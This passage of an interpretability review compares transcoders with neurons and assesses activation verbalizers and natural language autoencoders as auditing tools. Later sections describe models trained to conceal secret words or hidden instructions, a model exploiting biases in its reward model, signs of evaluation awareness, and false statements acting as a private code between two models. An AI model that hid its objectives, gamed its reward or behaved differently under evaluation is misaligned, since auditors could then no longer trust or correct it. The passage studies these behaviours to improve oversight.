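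It isn't clear whether these bigram latents belong to the network, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are unsure themselves. A common bigram is a repeated data point, much like p in Olah's toy model, so sparse training can lead a transcoder to give it a latent whether or not the network processes it as a unit. Training choices also affect how often latents match the bigram. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder's latents matched it 21.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for an otherwise similar TopK transcoder.

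A second case looks more like a real improvement on neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red" or "ted". A TopK transcoder had two latents that were most active on "red" alone. Their decoder directions were closer to weighted sums of four neurons (similarities of 0.85 and 0.78) than to any single neuron (at most 0.73 and 0.58).

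These latents are clearly connected to the network's weights, and each has a simpler meaning than any of the neurons it combines. But this result comes from one prompt, and on that prompt the circuit from the public Gemma transcoder contained only copies of the three neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more strongly a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. They could be right, but a latent that correctly summarised the work of several layers wouldn't look like a single neuron either.

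They studied base models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes to the input, so it doesn't measure how well transcoders predict the effect of large interventions.

### A network with known units

None of these experiments had a known right answer to check against. Shabalin and Piotrowski partly avoided this problem by training an MLP to imitate an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B. This student had the same form as the block, so at full width it could have copied the block exactly. It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but just 72.6% of the block's neurons had a match in the student. At an eighth of the width, the student still left only 15.2% of the variance unexplained, but just 0.9% of the neurons had a match. So even a tool with the right architecture can reproduce a block's outputs well without finding its units.

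In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model whose units are easier to recover, and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output, so the output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, eight of them active at a time. For each true output vector, they found the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the similarities.

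| Tool | Unexplained variance | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |
| SAE | 3.8% | 0.465 |

For comparison, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.23. The SAE's result is poor, given that the outputs are sparse sums of the kind it assumes and the correct dictionary would fit them perfectly. The transcoder has the harder task because it isn't given the output it has to produce, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is why it does better. An SAE can use any set of directions that adds up to the output, but a transcoder also has to predict from the input when each direction is needed.

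The test favours transcoders, since the block they had to imitate is built like a transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues address part of this concern by changing the number of active latents to 4 or 16 and by trying BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The transcoder scored higher every time, for example 0.661 to 0.378 with four active latents. But all of these variants still resemble the sparse block much more than the dense, gated MLPs of ordinary language models. Even under these favourable conditions, the average score of 0.709 is well below a perfect score.

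In a second experiment, they compressed the 8,192 sparse neurons into an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the sparse ones, which often had unrelated meanings. If ordinary language models resemble this compressed network, a latent that copies a neuron is faithful to how the network computes but has the same mixture of meanings. A latent that separated those meanings would be easier to understand, but to be more than a convenient description, it would also have to predict what the network does when someone intervenes on it. The Jacobian results suggest that few latents in current transcoders would pass even the mildest version of that test.

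## Decoders that answer in natural language

Verbalizers are the most expressive interpreters in use because they bring a language model's general knowledge. Suppose a verbalizer can tell from an activation only that the text mentions the United States. If we ask it about the currency, it can answer "the dollar" whether or not the model under study (the target) had retrieved that fact. We learn about the target from the verbalizer's answers only if they contain privileged information, meaning information we can get from the target's internal states but not from its input text or its answers to prompts.

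### How activations enter the verbalizer

Patchscopes, developed by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, is the crude version. It replaces one of an untrained verbalizer's activations with one from the target model, and the verbalizer then continues a prompt such as "The name of the city is". If the two models differ, a fitted linear map with an offset first translates the activation. It usually isn't clear which verbalizer layer should receive the activation, so the standard evaluation tries every layer and counts a correct answer from any of them. With Llama 3.1 8B, that means 32 attempts per question.

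Latent interpretation tuning (LIT), from Pan and colleagues, gives the verbalizer more information. It takes the target's activations at one layer for every input token and inserts them all into the verbalizer's first layer. It also fine-tunes the verbalizer on LatentQA's questions and answers.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broaden this training. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token per activation. After its second layer, the oracle adds the target's activation v to its own activation h at the placeholder:

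h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds: LatentQA questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The prediction examples need no labels, so researchers can generate them from any text.

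### The text alone does as well

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested Patchscopes and LIT on a task that earlier studies had used to support them. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, a country, and the verbalizer has to name its currency from the activations. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

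| Method | Country's currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Input text only | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Text rebuilt from activations | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

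With Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, ahead of LIT (0.61) and Patchscopes (0.27). With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the text-only baseline on both questions about athletes. But the verbalizer and the target were copies of the same model, with the same factual knowledge, so we can't determine from this task which of them a correct answer came from.

The last row of the table shows that a verbalizer wouldn't need to be given the text. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama then read the reconstruction and answered the question. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem already implied that activations determine the text, and this experiment shows that a trained model can recover enough of the text to match LIT's average.

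A single activation contains less of the text. Answers from reconstructions based on one activation averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes, which fell to about 0.1 when limited to layer 15 and one attempt. The paper says that reconstruction always outperforms LIT when both use only layer 15, but in its table LIT scores higher on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). Reconstructed text therefore explains most of LIT's performance, but perhaps not all of it.

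### When the two models know different things

To find out which model's knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each of them a country, a sport, and a favourite food, drink, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then gave the target a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the verbalizer for that person's attributes.

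The data came in three versions. In the original, attributes fit the names, so a model could guess them from stereotypes. The shuffled version reassigned the attributes at random, and the fantasy version used made-up names and attributes. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes.

| Data the target learned | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
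| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's accuracy fell almost to zero when stereotypes no longer predicted the right answers. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled data, mostly on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and it gets one guess per layer. When Li and colleagues scored the answers about the shuffled target against the original attributes, accuracy rose. The verbalizer was describing attributes it associated with the name instead of the different ones the target had learned.

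They then reversed the roles by fine-tuning the verbalizer on the fantasy data and leaving the target alone. This is the closest analogue of a control task. Just as a network can't know a probe's random labels, this target can't know the invented facts, so any success belongs to the verbalizer. For comparison, they also tested the case where both models had learned the facts. The averages over the six attributes are:

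| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Teaching the target the facts made no apparent difference. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of values could be right about a tenth of the time by guessing, and Patchscopes makes many guesses. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero in the second row, because the target had not learned the facts, but guessing makes zero too strict a baseline for these numbers. The scores therefore overstate how often the verbalizer matched the right fact to the right person, though they still show that verbalizers will attribute their own knowledge to a target that lacks it.

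The zero on the fantasy data has a second possible explanation. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to find there. A model can store a person's favourite food without retrieving it every time the name appears in the input.

### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues replied with tests in which the input text doesn't reveal the answer, either directly or through a stereotype. In the main test, called Taboo, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. On a second set of target models, which had learned to follow hidden instructions without revealing them, the oracle's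 lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

This answers part of the objection. An oracle that rebuilt the prompt perfectly still couldn't identify the word, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The oracle also couldn't have learned from its own training which of the 20 words belonged to which copy. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out that without the activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles they tested were right more than 5% of the time.

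The information must therefore come from the target, but the oracle may still compute part of the answer itself. If the target is about to output a hint about tides and craters, an oracle that is a capable language model can infer "moon" from the hint. The word would then be decodable from the activations in the same sense that XOR was decodable from two stored bits.

Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the test with invented people, using their own version of the shuffled data. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to 14% for oracles on the open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had again trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the facts in training. The scores are low, but so was the linear probe's score in the study by Li and colleagues. The target models' knowledge was also brittle, since they answered over 80% of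 open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

### Tests that resist text inversion

Most uses of an oracle don't involve a planted secret. A researcher might ask why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and an oracle could give a plausible answer by reconstructing the reasoning and commenting on it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove this shortcut from the training data. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

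They also released AObench, a set of tests meant to resist text inversion. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, such as using activations from several layers and from the target's own writing, raised it to 0.435. The answers became less vague and contained fewer invented details.

The new questions prevent simple lookup, but an oracle that starts as a copy of the target can still answer them by reconstructing the first part of the reasoning and continuing it, probably much as the target did. Taboo doesn't have this problem, because the oracle is a copy of the original model and only the fine-tuned model contains the secret.

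A direct comparison with a text reader is therefore still necessary. In one such test, the oracle was asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was asked the same question with the full text. This is encouraging, but the oracle had been specially trained to answer questions of this kind, unlike the text reader. Bauer and colleagues also found that extra training on narrow tasks never made oracles outperform simple linear probes.

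### Blind spots

An oracle's failure to mention something is not reliable evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows why. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on activations from each copy. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf".

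For models trained only on the hinting game, oracles were worst at naming the hidden word when they had been trained on a model hiding the same word. They named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse outright, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

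A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracle's fine-tuning a few layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, which suggests that the oracle had learned not to pass the word on to its output. A plausible reason is that a trace present in every training activation never helps answer any particular training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

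The same study partly addresses the worry about hints. The standard oracle still did well when the hint-giving models were writing fixed, uninformative text. In that case, the models were not preparing a hint from which the oracle could have inferred the word.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little to go on. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of attaching a confidence to each answer in Taboo, using 6,000 samples for each method and oracle:

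- Stated confidence: the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.
- Agreement: the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
- Forced choice: the researcher supplies the 20 candidate words, and the oracle assigns each a probability.

The table gives accuracy and how well each confidence score separates correct from incorrect answers, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

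| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for practically every answer, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among an oracle's answers is a much better guide. Bauer and colleagues tested this on the same game, where an oracle's accuracy was 46.6%. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained, and accuracy on those was 94.3%.

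Forced choice gave the most accurate answers and the best confidence scores on every oracle. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words like "secret" or "password" rather than any of the 20 candidates, although the oracle's probabilities were often highest for the right candidate. Bauer and colleagues found something similar on yes-or-no questions about sycophancy. An oracle's accuracy was exactly 50% because it nearly always answered "No", but its probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.83.

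So an oracle's free-text answer can leave out information that the oracle has extracted. But forced choice requires the researcher to list the possible answers first, which makes the oracle more like an ordinary probe. An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't list them and has to rely on agreement between samples. That can also be misleading, because twenty samples from one oracle share its training and could agree on a stereotype or omit the same word.

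### What good reconstruction proves

Natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, give the verbalizer a fixed prompt instead of a question. The activation, scaled to a set length, replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer describes the activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance after the warm start and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

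The descriptions read like accounts of what the target is thinking, partly because of the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer began by imitating these lists, which were guesses because Opus saw no activations.

Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information for this reconstructor to recover much of the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this makes the description sufficient but does not make it faithful. In the extreme case, a description could quote the whole input, and the reconstructor, which starts out as a copy of the target's early layers, could recompute the activation from the quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, but descriptions are under 500 tokens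 long, which is too short to quote many of the inputs in full.

A description can also contain false claims that don't worsen the reconstruction, because the reconstructor may ignore them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) took 1,517 specific claims written by a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each to a false alternative. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it detects specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 8%. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the general subject.

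Some false claims may even help reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both end much like the real surname, which a reconstructor could use.

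Dingeto found a clearer case in small autoencoders trained on synthetic stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements, which seemed to work as a private code between the two models. When an independently trained reconstructor was given the same descriptions, dependence on these statements fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while dependence on true statements remained.

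Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the code isn't in the exact wording. But a paraphrase of "the singer is called Tracy" keeps the name, so these tests would miss a code made of false facts. Swapping the reconstructor is the better test, though Dingeto used it only on the synthetic models.

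**True claims that earn nothing.** Lek and colleagues point out the opposite problem. Activations have length one here, so the squared error is ‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2(h · ĥ). If many activations could have produced a description z, and their average is μ(z), the best possible reconstruction has an expected error of

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the activation is horizontal, saying so rules out half of them. But the remaining two average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as without a description.

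Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and had it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor recover the original. On three open models, this change reduced the share of claims that the text didn't support from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the descriptions remained about as useful for predicting properties of the text.

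### How much of a description is true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract checkable claims about the input from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a real historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

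Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce false claims, but the rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were not supported by the text. Yet a reader given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

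A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. The warm start taught verbalizers to describe what should come next, and a correct report of the target's prediction would count as unsupported. This doesn't account for the invented names, but the figures probably overstate how much of a description is wrong about the target.

Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner, in which autoencoders with different starting weights reconstructed activations about equally well, but some produced more plausible descriptions than others. As with SAE dictionaries, more than one description can give a low reconstruction error.

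In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor's output separates true descriptions from false ones. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each pair of descriptions into activations and checked which was closer to the real activation. The original description was closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer only 60.2% of the time when compared with copies in which another model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". That rate has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from chance.

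This confirms that identifying an activation is much easier than getting the details right. It is weaker evidence that the reconstructor can't recognise truth, because the test assumes that the original description is true. The test used a released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, and when Lek and colleagues examined such a verbalizer, they found that the text supported only about 7% of its claims. Both versions were therefore probably false in many pairs, and we would expect a score near 50% on those pairs even if the reconstructor could recognise truth. The sample was also small, with 35 comparisons.

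### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to change what the target does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of Opus's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

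In a second test, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced an edit that led to odd answers more often than a random edit of the same kind did. This result is more impressive than the rabbit result, because the rabbit edit might just have promoted the word "mouse".

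These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation with roughly the intended effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since one could steer with the difference between the reconstructions of any two sentences. To test the verbalizer, one would want to make the same edit to an equally fluent but wrong description and see whether steering works less well. Replacing Opus's activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme, although the same method worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

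### Checking descriptions against other evidence

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning the right language long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the answers. They later found such examples.

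In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance. A separate analysis using SAE latents also found an early representation of a number ending in 91, and found that this representation outweighed the tool's result.

Neither check relies on the reconstruction score, and the training data in particular is good evidence that the descriptions led to a real finding. But these are selected cases, so we can't estimate from them how often leads from descriptions turn out to be wrong.

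The researchers also tested whether descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

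Text inversion could produce this pattern too. Evaluation prompts are often recognizable as such, so a verbalizer that recovered some of the text could infer from it that the prompt was a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, which fits both explanations. The steering results are more informative. Pushing the target's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested changed the descriptions as predicted on all six evaluations. The verbalizer therefore responds to that direction when it is present, but this doesn't establish how much of the rate without steering comes from it.

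The last test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers. It had learned about these biases from fake research documents. Auditing agents that could read descriptions sometimes discovered this without access to the training data, but agents with SAEs didn't do so reliably. A few descriptions named the fictitious study.

However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had also learned about the fake study. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers report their own knowledge in this situation. For an auditor, it hardly matters whether the secret comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, since both come from the same model. But the source affects whether the verbalizer's answer is evidence that the target was thinking about the study at that token.

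Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring model, and earlier work with SAEs had also failed to find that concept in later layers. If the verbalizer had relied only on its own memory, the choice of layer should have made little difference. A more direct test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the fake documents, and count how often the verbalizer still mentioned the study.
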